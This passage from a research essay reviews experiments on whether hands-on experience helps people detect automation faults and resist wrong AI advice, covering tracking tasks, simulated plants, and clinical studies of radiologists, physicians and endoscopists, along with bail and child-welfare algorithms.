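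Ephrath blamed the extra work of flying by hand. (Gawron writes that workload rose with automation, but this may be a slip, since Gawron later favours an explanation in which manual control adds work.) William Rouse proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps people find faults if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them. Otherwise it only distracts them. Gawron finds this plausible, and it fits the results of both the simple cursor task and the demanding landing.

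*The Structure of Processing Resource Demands in Monitoring Automatic Systems* (Micalizzi, 1981) describes a model in which Curry and Ephrath had worked out similar conditions. The model predicts that monitors will detect faults faster than controllers when steering takes a lot of attention, when the person steering adapts slowly, or when noise hides the signs of a fault. These conditions concern what a person is doing when the fault occurs, so they don't tell us what the person should have done in earlier years.

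In Kessel and Wickens's second session, people who had used the skill earlier monitored better than beginners. Ephrath and Curry's landing experiment showed that people who already have the skill can notice more when they are not using it. All of its participants were professional pilots, so it could not show what a monitor without flying experience would have missed. The first result concerns earlier practice and the second concerns what a skilled person is doing while monitoring, so both are compatible with an overseer who has learned the work by hand but is free to watch while the machine does it.

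People monitoring a system also need spare attention to notice faults. Gawron reports a later experiment in which Wickens and Kessel gave people a second task. Mental arithmetic made monitors worse at detecting faults, but a second steering task did not. For people who were steering, the second steering task did more harm. An overseer with no controls to handle may therefore still miss errors if the job involves calculations, phone calls or writing up the previous case.

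### Players, coaches and gymnastics judges

Athletes have years of practice, far more than three days with a joystick. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten professional players, ten novices, and ten people who watched as much basketball as the players but did not play (five coaches and five sports journalists). Everyone watched films of free shots at a basket, half of which went in, and answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". Each film stopped at one of ten points, from 426 milliseconds after the start to 1,623 milliseconds, when the ball was close to the basket. The ball left the shooter's hand at 781 milliseconds.

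| Group | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct, of the shots they called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The last two columns follow from the average rates of correct and wrong answers. The players gave more correct answers than "I don't know" answers in clips of 568 milliseconds, which ended well before the ball left the hand. Coaches and journalists needed clips of 710 milliseconds to do the same, and novices needed 781. Aglioti and colleagues infer that the players could read the shooter's body, while the novices had to wait for the flight of the ball.

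Years of watching seem to have added little. Coaches and journalists made calls on more shots than novices did, but a smaller share of their calls were right. We would expect this if watching had made them more willing to answer but no better at telling the shots apart. However, the differences between these two groups are small enough to be chance. The gap between players and everyone else is much larger.

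In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement while people watched films, and measured how strongly their hand and forearm muscles responded. The muscles of both players and expert watchers responded more to basketball shots than to football kicks. Only the players showed an additional response, at a particular moment, to shots that were going to miss. This suggests that players detect a bad shot partly by using their own ability to shoot. Ryle thought competent critics do something similar.

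Aglioti and colleagues could not choose who became a professional, though. People who are unusually good at reading bodies may be more likely to become professionals, so the players' advantage may partly explain their careers. Kessel and Wickens avoided this problem by choosing which students would steer.

Judging gymnastics is closer to an overseer's job, because a judge has to find errors in someone else's performance. Pizzera, Möller and Plessner, in *Gaze behavior of gymnastics judges* (2018), asked 35 judges to mark videos of 21 gymnasts performing a skill on the vault. The researchers found that judges with a higher licence did better, but they found no difference in performance between judges who could do the skill themselves and judges who could not. This was even though the judges who could do it looked at much the same parts of the gymnast as the highly licensed judges did, with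 more attention to the feet.

The evidence on judges is mixed, because earlier work on the balance beam found an advantage for judges who could perform the skill. Being able to do the task may matter more when the evidence is incomplete. A basketball player has to predict a shot from the first half-second of a movement, while a vault judge sees the whole performance and knows what counts as a fault. The effect of the licence also suggests that judges need schooling or practice in judging. For overseers, the equivalent would be practice in checking recommendations, including wrong ones.

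### Running a sugar factory and answering questions about it

Practice can also be compared with what people are able to say. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), Berry and Broadbent had people run small computer simulations and then answer written questions about how these worked. One simulation, a sugar factory, became a standard test in later research. The player chooses how many workers to employ and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. As Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, explain, the factory follows a simple rule:

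*new output* = 2 × *workers* − *previous output*

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons, and both range from 1 to 12. On about two-thirds of turns, the computer also randomly raises or lowers output by a thousand tons.

The rule is hard to guess because the same decision has different results depending on the factory's current output. Without the random part, a player who starts at 6,000 tons and employs 800 workers gets 10,000 tons. If she keeps 800 workers, output falls back to 6,000 and then rises to 10,000 again. A player at 9,000 tons can stay there with 900 workers, but 900 workers would take a factory from 6,000 tons to 12,000.

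Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people significantly better at controlling such systems but had no effect on their ability to answer questions about the systems. People who controlled the factory well even tended to answer worse than people who controlled it badly. Broadbent and others took this as a sign of two separate ways of learning, a deliberate one that produces knowledge people can report and a passive one that produces skill they cannot put into words. On this reading, the experiments look like good evidence for tacit knowledge, and so for the value of hands-on experience.

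In a typical question, people were told that the factory had 600 workers and an output of 6,000 tons, and had to predict its next output if the workforce changed to 900. (The answer is 12,000 tons.) An overseer must make a very similar prediction when an AI recommends employing 900 workers. If practice in running the factory doesn't help people predict the result of a given decision, it may not help them much to judge a decision that an AI proposes.

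Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for why good controllers answer questions poorly. A player who quickly reaches 9,000 tons and stays near it keeps seeing the same few combinations of workers and output, while a player who keeps missing the target sees more of the 144 possible combinations. The questions are drawn from all 144, so the worse player may have met more of the situations in the test. In two experiments, Buchner and colleagues found, as predicted but only under certain conditions, that better controllers had seen fewer combinations and that people who had seen more combinations answered more questions correctly.

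If this is right, the range of situations people have handled matters as well as how smoothly they handle them. An operator who has kept a plant steady for years may have seen very little of how it behaves when it is unsteady. Faults make a plant unsteady, and wrong recommendations can too. Years of service and a good production record would be poor measures of whether such an operator could recognise a fault or a wrong recommendation.

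Someone who knows the factory's equation can work out the expected result for every combination, including those she has never seen. Buchner and colleagues expect people who learn an equivalent rule to do well both at controlling the factory and at answering questions about it. Few workplaces have a rule this short, though, and a radiologist has no equation for identifying tumours. Where a rule does exist, such as the income limit for a benefit, an overseer gains little by rediscovering it through practice.

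### Teaching principles or procedures

An organisation that teaches overseers in words must still choose between explaining how the system works and telling them what to do when something goes wrong. Morris and Rouse (1985) tested both approaches in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving*, using PLANT, a simulated production process in which fluid flows through tanks connected by valves. All four groups of participants received minimal instructions. One group received nothing else, one also received operating guidelines, one also learned the dynamic relationships between parts of the system, and one received both.

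Based on research with PLANT and two related simulators, TASK and FAULT, Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990) thought that traditional operator training gave theory more weight than its practical value justified. In *Process*, they argued that training should stay close to what operators may have to do and give them a set of procedures for managing faults. A person who can explain distillation but does not know which screen to open when an alarm sounds will lose time, much like Ryle's chess player, who knew the maxims but could not use them in a game.

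These studies compare one kind of teaching with another, so they cannot show that teaching replaces practice. Jelsma and Bijlstra noted that operators of automated plants get little practice in dealing with faults, because faults are rare, and they built a simulator of an alcohol distillery to provide more. The trainer can choose when its controllers fail, its valves stick or its pipes leak.

The leak shows why some theory is still worth teaching. When fluid escapes, the automatic controllers adjust the valves to keep the readings within their limits, which can delay the alarm. But the distillate and residue coming out no longer add up to the feed going in. An operator who knows that these amounts should match can detect the leak by comparing them, even if she has never seen a leak before.

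A procedure works well for faults its writer foresaw. "Compare the outflow with the feed every hour" would catch this leak even if the operator had forgotten the reason for the check. For a novel fault, someone has to work out what the normal relationships imply, and a principle helps them do that unless the fault leaves those relationships intact. So the case against teaching too much theory does not show that operators need none.

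The steering experiments also don't show that hands-on practice prepares people for novel faults. Kessel and Wickens let their students practise with both the normal and the faulty cursor on the training day, then tested them on the same kind of change. The students who had trained by steering were better at noticing a fault that they had already felt many times. A broad sense of what normal scans look like may help a radiologist who faces a type of AI mistake that nobody has recorded, but the cursor experiment did not test this.

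### From a moving cursor to an AI recommendation

The students in Kessel and Wickens's study faced a fault about every 30 seconds, so each had around 150 chances to detect one over the two test days. An overseer whose AI errs 1% of the time would have to check about 15,000 recommendations to see as many errors, which would take 375 working days at 40 a day. People also watch differently when they expect a fault every half-minute than when they haven't seen one for a week.

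Gawron describes research by Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) in which people tracked a target, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. They detected 70% of malfunctions when they did the engine task themselves, but less than 40% when they monitored an automated system doing it. In another experiment by the same team, people detected a smaller share of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. Kessel and Wickens's results don't show whether earlier steering would still help when faults are rare, because their monitors never had long periods without a fault.

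The students also got the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skill. The cursor went back to normal as soon as they correctly pulled the trigger, and after each trial they learned how well they had detected the faults. Overseers, like the loan officer in the earlier example, often get much less feedback, so they may learn less about faults in a year of work than the students did in three days of steering.

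Some faults are also much easier to notice than others. Gawron reviews a 1968 study of simulated landings in which Vreuls and colleagues introduced several kinds of autopilot failure. When the autopilot made the aircraft drift slowly, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures and took about 7 seconds on average to detect the drift. When the autopilot simply stopped controlling the aircraft, they missed 39 of 216 and took about 16 seconds on average. A caution light reduced the number of misses.

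Wrong AI advice can be even harder to notice than a fault in a tracking task, because a wrong diagnosis often has the same format and stated confidence as a right one. Steering taught the students which visible movements to look for, but a score of 0.82 on a loan application gives the overseer no movement to watch and no control stick to feel. The closest equivalent is in control rooms, where an operator can watch the methanol tank's pressure respond to the AI's setting. For a mammogram or a benefit claim, the evidence from tracking tasks supports hands-on experience only by analogy.

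Jelsma and Bijlstra, following Morris and colleagues, draw a distinction that is useful for testing such analogies. A simulator's *physical fidelity* is how much it looks like the real system, and its *psychological fidelity* is how closely its problems resemble those that operators have to solve. A joystick and a cursor roughly resemble an autopilot in both respects, but don't resemble the checking of a diagnosis in either. The sugar factory looks nothing like a loan office, but its written questions require the same kind of prediction about a proposed decision.

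One experiment in Gawron's review does involve a machine that gives advice. Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) asked 30 students of maritime studies to deal with disturbances on a simulated ship. Some had a support system that diagnosed the problem by itself. The others got the same advice, but only after entering values from the subsystems that were behaving abnormally. The students with the fully automated system took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered the values approached problems in a more structured way.

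These students benefited from doing only part of the job by hand. Having to look up the evidence and type it in kept them in contact with the ship's condition. An organisation could add such a step to oversight even where nobody does the full task manually any more, for instance by asking a caseworker to enter the applicant's income before the AI shows its decision. However, Kerstholt and Passenier compared how people acted on the same advice, not how well they caught wrong advice.

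## Do experienced practitioners resist wrong AI advice better than novices?

Several research teams have given health professionals wrong AI suggestions and compared how more and less experienced people responded. In most of these experiments, the experienced people gave more right answers when the AI was wrong, but they still accepted a large share of the bad advice. Talent or schooling, rather than experience, may explain part of their advantage.

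### Wrong scores on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers presented as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were right, so the radiologists had some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

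When the AI's suggestion was right, every group of radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists did so in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8%, and the very experienced in 45.5%. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study.

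Greater suspicion of the AI does not explain the veterans' lead. The inexperienced readers wrongly overrode 20.3% of the correct suggestions, so they were about as likely to spoil a right suggestion as to fix a wrong one. The very experienced readers spoiled 17.7% of the right suggestions and fixed 45.5% of the wrong ones, so they had better discrimination. (Readers can also reject a wrong suggestion and then pick another wrong category, so all the groups may have sensed more errors than they fixed.)

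Only five of the study's 27 radiologists were very experienced, according to RSNA, so one or two unusually good readers could have raised that group's average a lot. Dratsch and colleagues also compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions, but didn't compare either with readings made without a suggestion. The very experienced radiologists might have done better on those 12 mammograms even without AI.

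### Starting ahead or holding on

A veteran may do better than a novice on cases the AI gets wrong for two reasons. She may be more likely to get those cases right without the AI's help, or she may be better at keeping a right answer when the AI contradicts it. Researchers can tell these explanations apart only if the same people also judge the cases without the AI.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers, who examined 20 scans of brain arteries for aneurysms (weak spots that bulge), once with AI markings and once without. On half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Without the AI, the inexperienced and the very experienced readers both rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable, and the moderately experienced readers rated 60% that way. With the false markings, the figure fell to 23% for the inexperienced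 readers and 47% for the moderately experienced, but stayed at 63% for the very experienced.

Because the three groups started at the same level, the veterans must have done better on these scans because of how they responded to the AI. This is the clearest sign in any of the experiments that experience itself protects people from wrong AI advice, but each group had only three readers.

A much larger study is less favorable to experienced practitioners. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed photographs of 21 eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care physicians in Sweden and asked them to decide whether each ear was normal, had fluid behind the eardrum or had an acute infection. The participants then saw the same images again in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One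 of the researchers had made up these probabilities, which favored the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

| Clinical experience | Right without AI | Right with wrong AI | Points lost | Right diagnoses given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 17% | 18 | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 55% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 | about 47% |

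The table covers only the three images with wrong AI advice. The last column shows how often people who were right without the AI switched to a wrong diagnosis after seeing its advice. It is derived from the ratio of right diagnoses given up to right diagnoses kept, which Hedman and colleagues calculated for each group.

The most experienced physicians had a ratio of 0.9, which means that they gave up nearly half of their right diagnoses when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' did. Hedman and colleagues write that the wrong suggestions did not mislead this group. They seem to base this on the ratio, which was above 1 for all the other groups. The AI did not cause every switch. Participants also dropped 9% of their right diagnoses when the AI agreed with them, and they may have wavered more on these three images, which they found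 harder than the rest.

The most experienced physicians were 21 points ahead of the students before either group saw the wrong advice and 19 points ahead afterwards, so most of their lead came from knowing more about eardrums. They also gave up a smaller share of their right answers than the students did, which seems to have helped, but the difference is modest and comes from only three images.

### Radiographers and autism specialists

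*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked at X-rays of areas from the fingers to the upper arm, for up to three patients, and said whether they showed a problem. The study used a real AI that had done well on laboratory images but was right about only 12 of the 21 patients in the study. For one patient with an abnormality, it gave the wrong diagnosis with a stated confidence of 99.3%.

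When the AI was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. The students' drop was about twice as large, but the difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, and the figures after the AI's diagnosis come from only 53 decisions by students and 39 by radiographers. The evidence that students were more easily swayed is clearer. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they reported changing their minds 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for radiographers. The radiographers seem to have lost little by changing their minds less often, because they gained about as much as the students when the AI was right.

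Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) found the largest gap between experienced practitioners and novices. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, they tested software that highlights behaviours in a child's medical notes, matches them to the official criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, fully trained clinicians made the right decision in four of six cases, while those still in training did so in none of four.

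This difference was statistically significant, but ten decisions about two children are very little evidence. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes that revealed the diagnosis. When other participants judged that child without the software, the pattern reversed: trainees were right three times out of four, and both fully trained clinicians were wrong. With so few decisions, the result depends heavily on who happened to get which case.

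### Heart sounds and a failing AI

An overseer may also have to notice that an AI has stopped working properly. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in the heart-sound experiment that led them to propose two standards for oversight. Forty-eight participants, whom the researchers describe as physicians, listened to 40 recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. For each one, they also saw two kinds of graph of the sound and a short description of the patient. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

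The AI then got steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In that last set, the graphs and the sound also came from different recordings, which should have been another sign that something was wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where guessing would have scored 50%. Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so they still rejected more than half of them. The failing AI lowered their accuracy on a task they could otherwise do fairly well, since participants who judged the recordings before seeing its suggestion did as well in the last block as in the first.

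Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the AI's. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing* technique, because it makes people think the case through before the AI can influence them. It did not help, contrary to what Schlicker and colleagues expected. In the last block, participants who classified first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%.

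That result is hard to explain by a lack of skill, because the people who answered first had already shown that they could classify the sounds before they gave up many of their right answers. Anchoring, the effect in the car-price example, can't be the whole explanation either, since they had formed their own view before the AI gave its answer. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Over the blocks, those who answered first became less confident in their initial answers, even though these were no less accurate. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

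After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed it getting worse. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may explain part of the decline. The researchers also cannot tell how much of the fall in the last block came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched graphs.

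Schlicker and colleagues report that experience did not affect their results, but this is weak evidence that it makes no difference. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians working under supervision, and only 11 were experienced physicians. Few worked in cardiology. When the researchers added work experience to their statistical models, the AI's decline still lowered accuracy. This doesn't show whether the decline harmed experienced physicians less, and 11 people are too few to answer that question well.

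| Study | Participants | Design | AI wrong on | Result when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | Every mammogram came with a suggestion | 12 of 40 mammograms | Correct: 20% inexperienced, 25% moderately experienced, 46% very experienced |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | 9 readers | Same scans with and without AI | 10 of 20 scans | Rated unremarkable: inexperienced 63% to 23%, very experienced unchanged at 63% |
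| Hedman and colleagues | 259 students and physicians | Same images without AI, then with it | 3 of 21 images | Correct: students 35% to 17%, most experienced 56% to 36% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 student and qualified radiographers | Own answer first, then AI feedback | 9 of 21 examinations | Correct: students 59% to 49%, radiographers 69% to 64% |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians | Two cases each with AI and two without | 2 of 8 cases | Correct: trainees 0 of 4, trained clinicians 4 of 6 |
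| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 students and physicians | Half answered before seeing the AI | 1, 4, 5 and then 10 of 10 recordings | Overall accuracy fell from 81% to 58%; no effect of experience found |

### Counting results across studies

A wider search gives mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice, 34 of which looked at expertise. This evidence is separate from the six experiments in the table, which the review could not have included because each had fewer than 30 participants or appeared after its search in May 2025.

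Nine of the studies found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree. Non-experts gained more in six studies, and experts gained more in two. Five studies found that experts followed the AI's advice less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship between expertise and following the advice.

The counts on performance do not show who handles wrong advice better. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and novices follow it more than experts do. The novices will gain more overall because they have more to learn from the correct suggestions, even if the wrong ones mislead them more often. Someone who looked only at average performance could conclude that expertise helps little in overseeing this AI.

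Jackson and colleagues found only two studies that directly reported that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. They also found that experts tended to trust AI less, or think it less helpful, in four of the five studies that measured attitudes. Some of the experts' resistance may therefore come from a general reluctance to follow AI, which would also make them reject good advice. The mammogram results suggest that experts may also resist wrong advice because they are better at telling it from good advice.

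Long before current AI systems existed, researchers had found that experts were vulnerable to relying too much on automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of automated and decision-support systems. They concluded that experts and beginners both show complacency and automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. In their account, both problems depend on attention. People check an automated system less when other tasks compete for their attention, and experts cannot apply their expertise to evidence they do not look at.

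An older experiment shows that some of these errors have little to do with skill. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes students who did a simplified flying task on a computer. Forty of them had an aid that told them what to do when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. Six times, the aid told them to do something that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, they followed it 3.92 of those six times, and only one student never did.

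These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They had the explicit knowledge they needed and could have caught the error by glancing at a gauge. Skitka's experiment did not include pilots, so it cannot show whether they would have done better. But if people follow bad advice even when checking it takes no special skill, a lack of skill cannot be the only reason, and more experience with the work may not fully solve the problem.

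### Years of service and skill

The studies disagree partly because most measure experience by years of work or level of training, which can be a poor guide to skill at the particular task. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge this. Without the AI, medical students in their study diagnosed 64% of eardrums correctly, compared with 61% for physicians with up to five years of experience. The students had all completed a course on ear, nose and throat diseases. About a third of the physicians in the most experienced group were still training as specialists in general practice.

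Doctors may also get less feedback from years in a clinic than one would expect. A doctor usually has to test how well an eardrum moves to be sure whether there is fluid behind it, but Hedman and colleagues note that primary care clinics do not always do this test even when they have the equipment. A doctor who skips it may look at thousands of ears without finding out which diagnoses were wrong. Long practice of this kind does not meet Kahneman and Klein's feedback condition. Even the most experienced group recognised fluid in only 54% of the images that showed it.

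A better comparison would group people by their accuracy on similar cases without the AI, as well as by years of experience. If veterans and novices with the same unaided accuracy still differ when the AI is wrong, then veterans have gained something besides accuracy from experience, perhaps confidence in a sound judgement. Of the six experiments, only the one on aneurysms comes close to this comparison, because its groups happened to have similar accuracy without the AI.

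### False alarms and missed problems

The studies also differ in the kind of mistake the AI makes. In the aneurysm experiment, it marked harmless features. Dratsch and colleagues report that inexperienced readers were more likely than the other groups to follow the AI when it assigned too high a category. In both cases, the AI overstated what was in the image. A false alarm directs the reader to a particular spot, where an experienced reader can recognise a harmless variation in an artery.

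When an AI misses a cancer, it doesn't mark a spot for the person reading the scan to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes an experiment in which the AI wrongly indicated that some mammograms with cancer were clear. The share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. AuntMinnie does not break the results down by experience, so it is unclear whether experienced readers would have kept looking. If most of their advantage lies in dismissing false alarms, it will help least when the AI misses disease.

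### Errors in the laboratory and in the clinic

All six experiments used an AI that was wrong far more often than a hospital would want from a working system. The error rate was 14% in the eardrum study, 30% in the mammogram study and 43% in the radiography study. Researchers need many errors to get usable results from a short session, but such high error rates make the results hard to apply to ordinary work.

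Frequent errors in these experiments could make people more alert than they would be in practice. In the engine-monitoring research described earlier, people caught a smaller share of the automation's failures when failures were rarer. A very experienced radiologist who fixes 46% of the errors when almost a third of the suggestions are wrong may fix a smaller share when only one in a hundred is wrong. But a radiologist at work can look at earlier scans or ask a colleague, which most participants could not do. Her patients are also real, which should give her a stronger reason to check.

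*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments of this kind as signals of harm, not proof of its size. It also describes the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which involved more than 105,000 women. Radiologists who worked with an AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. The trial did not measure how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong, but its results show that people can be prone to automation bias and still do better with a good AI than without it.

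The radiographers took part in 2021, and the participants in the eardrum and heart-sound experiments between 2023 and 2024, so none of them worked with a current system. This matters less for the mammogram, eardrum and heart-sound experiments, because the researchers chose the AI's answers and the results did not depend on how good the AI was. These experiments measured how people respond to wrong suggestions, which newer systems can also make.

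Newer systems may change that response. The suggestions in these experiments were mostly a category, a probability or a mark on an image, while a chatbot can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. Only three of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In three others, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Experienced doctors' advantage over novices may grow with such systems if they are better at spotting bad arguments, or shrink if the arguments sound like those of an experienced colleague.

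### Less damage, but not reliable oversight

Experience can reduce the harm from wrong advice without making oversight reliable. Over the 40 mammograms, the AI alone would have been right 70% of the time. Based on the figures that Dratsch and colleagues report, the inexperienced radiologists who saw its advice were right about 62% of the time, the moderately experienced 64%, and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group did better than the AI alone, by an average of about half a mammogram out of 40.

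A better AI would be harder to improve on. If the very experienced radiologists kept the same rates with an AI that errs 5% of the time, they would fix about 23 of the 50 errors in 1,000 mammograms but wrongly override 168 correct suggestions. Together they would be about 80% accurate, compared with 95% for the AI alone. This calculation is only illustrative, because people would probably override a more accurate AI less often, and a category that is slightly off may do no harm. But it shows that veterans can catch more errors than novices and still make the final decisions less accurate than the AI's own.

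The eardrum study found a similar result. The AI was correct on 86% of the images. The most experienced physicians were correct on 69% alone and 80% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI's own score. In the heart-sound experiment, participants using the AI did worse than unaided participants as soon as the AI's performance began to decline. They outperformed the AI only once it had become much worse than unaided participants.

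In the eardrum study, accuracy also depended more on whether the AI was right than on who was checking it. The most experienced physicians got 87% of the images right when the AI was correct and 36% when it was wrong, a gap of 51 points. The images the AI got wrong were harder, but that explains only about 15 points of the gap. On the same images, the most experienced physicians were 19 points ahead of the students.

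Employers therefore have some reason to choose a veteran over a novice, especially if the veteran has proved her skill on similar cases, but they should still expect her to miss many of the AI's errors. Adding a second veteran would help less than it would if their misses were independent, because both would see the same suggestion, which could mislead them in the same way. If two radiologists each missed 54% of the AI's errors independently, about 30% would get past both, and shared mistakes would raise that figure. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects the decisions of teams as well as individuals.

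## When experienced people override an AI, are they right?

Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study overrode some of the AI's correct suggestions. Experience could make such mistakes rarer, because veterans can more easily recognize a correct recommendation, or more common, if they trust their own judgement too much.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues looked for both effects in 22 endoscopists, four of whom they classed as experts (*Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 2025). The endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They judged whether each video showed cancer or an early form of it, both with and without an AI. Pathologists had examined tissue from every case, so the researchers knew the right answers.

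In 16% of decisions, the AI was right but the endoscopist still gave the wrong diagnosis. Nearly always, this was someone who had been wrong without the AI and did not change their mind. In only 11 of 1,034 decisions did someone abandon a right diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. (The paper's abstract says that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but its tables show that 9% is the share of *changed* diagnoses that went wrong in this way.)

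Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a right diagnosis despite correct advice, and they suggest that experts may be averse to algorithms. This finding rests on few decisions. When the AI was right, experts changed 21 diagnoses, five for the worse, and non-experts changed 76, six for the worse. The finding holds if one counts only these changes, but experts changed few diagnoses of any kind. Of all the right diagnoses that the AI supported, experts abandoned 2.7% and non-experts 1.3%, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

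The counts in the paper allow a fuller comparison:

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 201 of 282 (71%) | 509 of 752 (68%) |
| Right with AI | 208 of 282 (74%) | 562 of 752 (75%) |
| Kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right | 41 of 57 (72%) | 113 of 183 (62%) |
| Right when the final diagnosis differed from the AI's | 14 of 60 (23%) | 41 of 160 (26%) |

When endoscopists' final judgment differed from the AI's, they were right only about a quarter of the time, and the experts did no better than the non-experts. In interviews, they often could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". That feeling was usually mistaken here, though such feelings can come from tacit knowledge. The experts were also more confident than the non-experts, whether or not they were right.

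Roser and colleagues estimate that if the endoscopists had trusted the AI blindly, they would have got around 16% more cases right. That estimate leaves out the 55 decisions in which the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong. Including them, accuracy would have risen by about 11 points, from 74% to 85%. The study had four experts, who were barely more accurate than their colleagues to begin with, so it can't tell us much about experts in general. The endoscopists were also watching videos, so they couldn't move the camera for a better look.

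### Judging an override without seeing the alternative

A tissue sample can show whether an endoscopist was right to reject an AI's diagnosis. Many decisions at work leave no such evidence. For example, when a loan officer rejects an applicant, the lender doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid.

A software fault gave researchers one way around this problem. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. It scores each call from 1 to 20 using the county's records on the family. The highest-risk calls also get a "mandatory" label, which means staff need a supervisor's approval to drop them. The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some of the records as zeros, so some of the scores were wrong.

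*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. If staff had simply followed the tool, they would have treated calls with the same displayed score alike, even when the correct scores differed.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) had no such fault to use. It studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, whose legal task was to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends) low. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention, and the judges could override it for any reason.

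A judge might override the algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or only because she wants to release more or fewer people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

*Δ* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate)

*M* is the share of released defendants who commit misconduct. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 (15%) commit misconduct. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If 10 of them (12.5%) would have committed misconduct, *Δ* is 15 − 12.5 = 2.5 points, and the judge's overrides made her decisions less accurate. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants the same way has a *Δ* of zero.

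The algorithm's 80 include people whom the judge detained, so we can't observe whether they would have missed a court date if released. Angelova and colleagues filled this gap using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges more or less at random within a shift. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released more of them than others.

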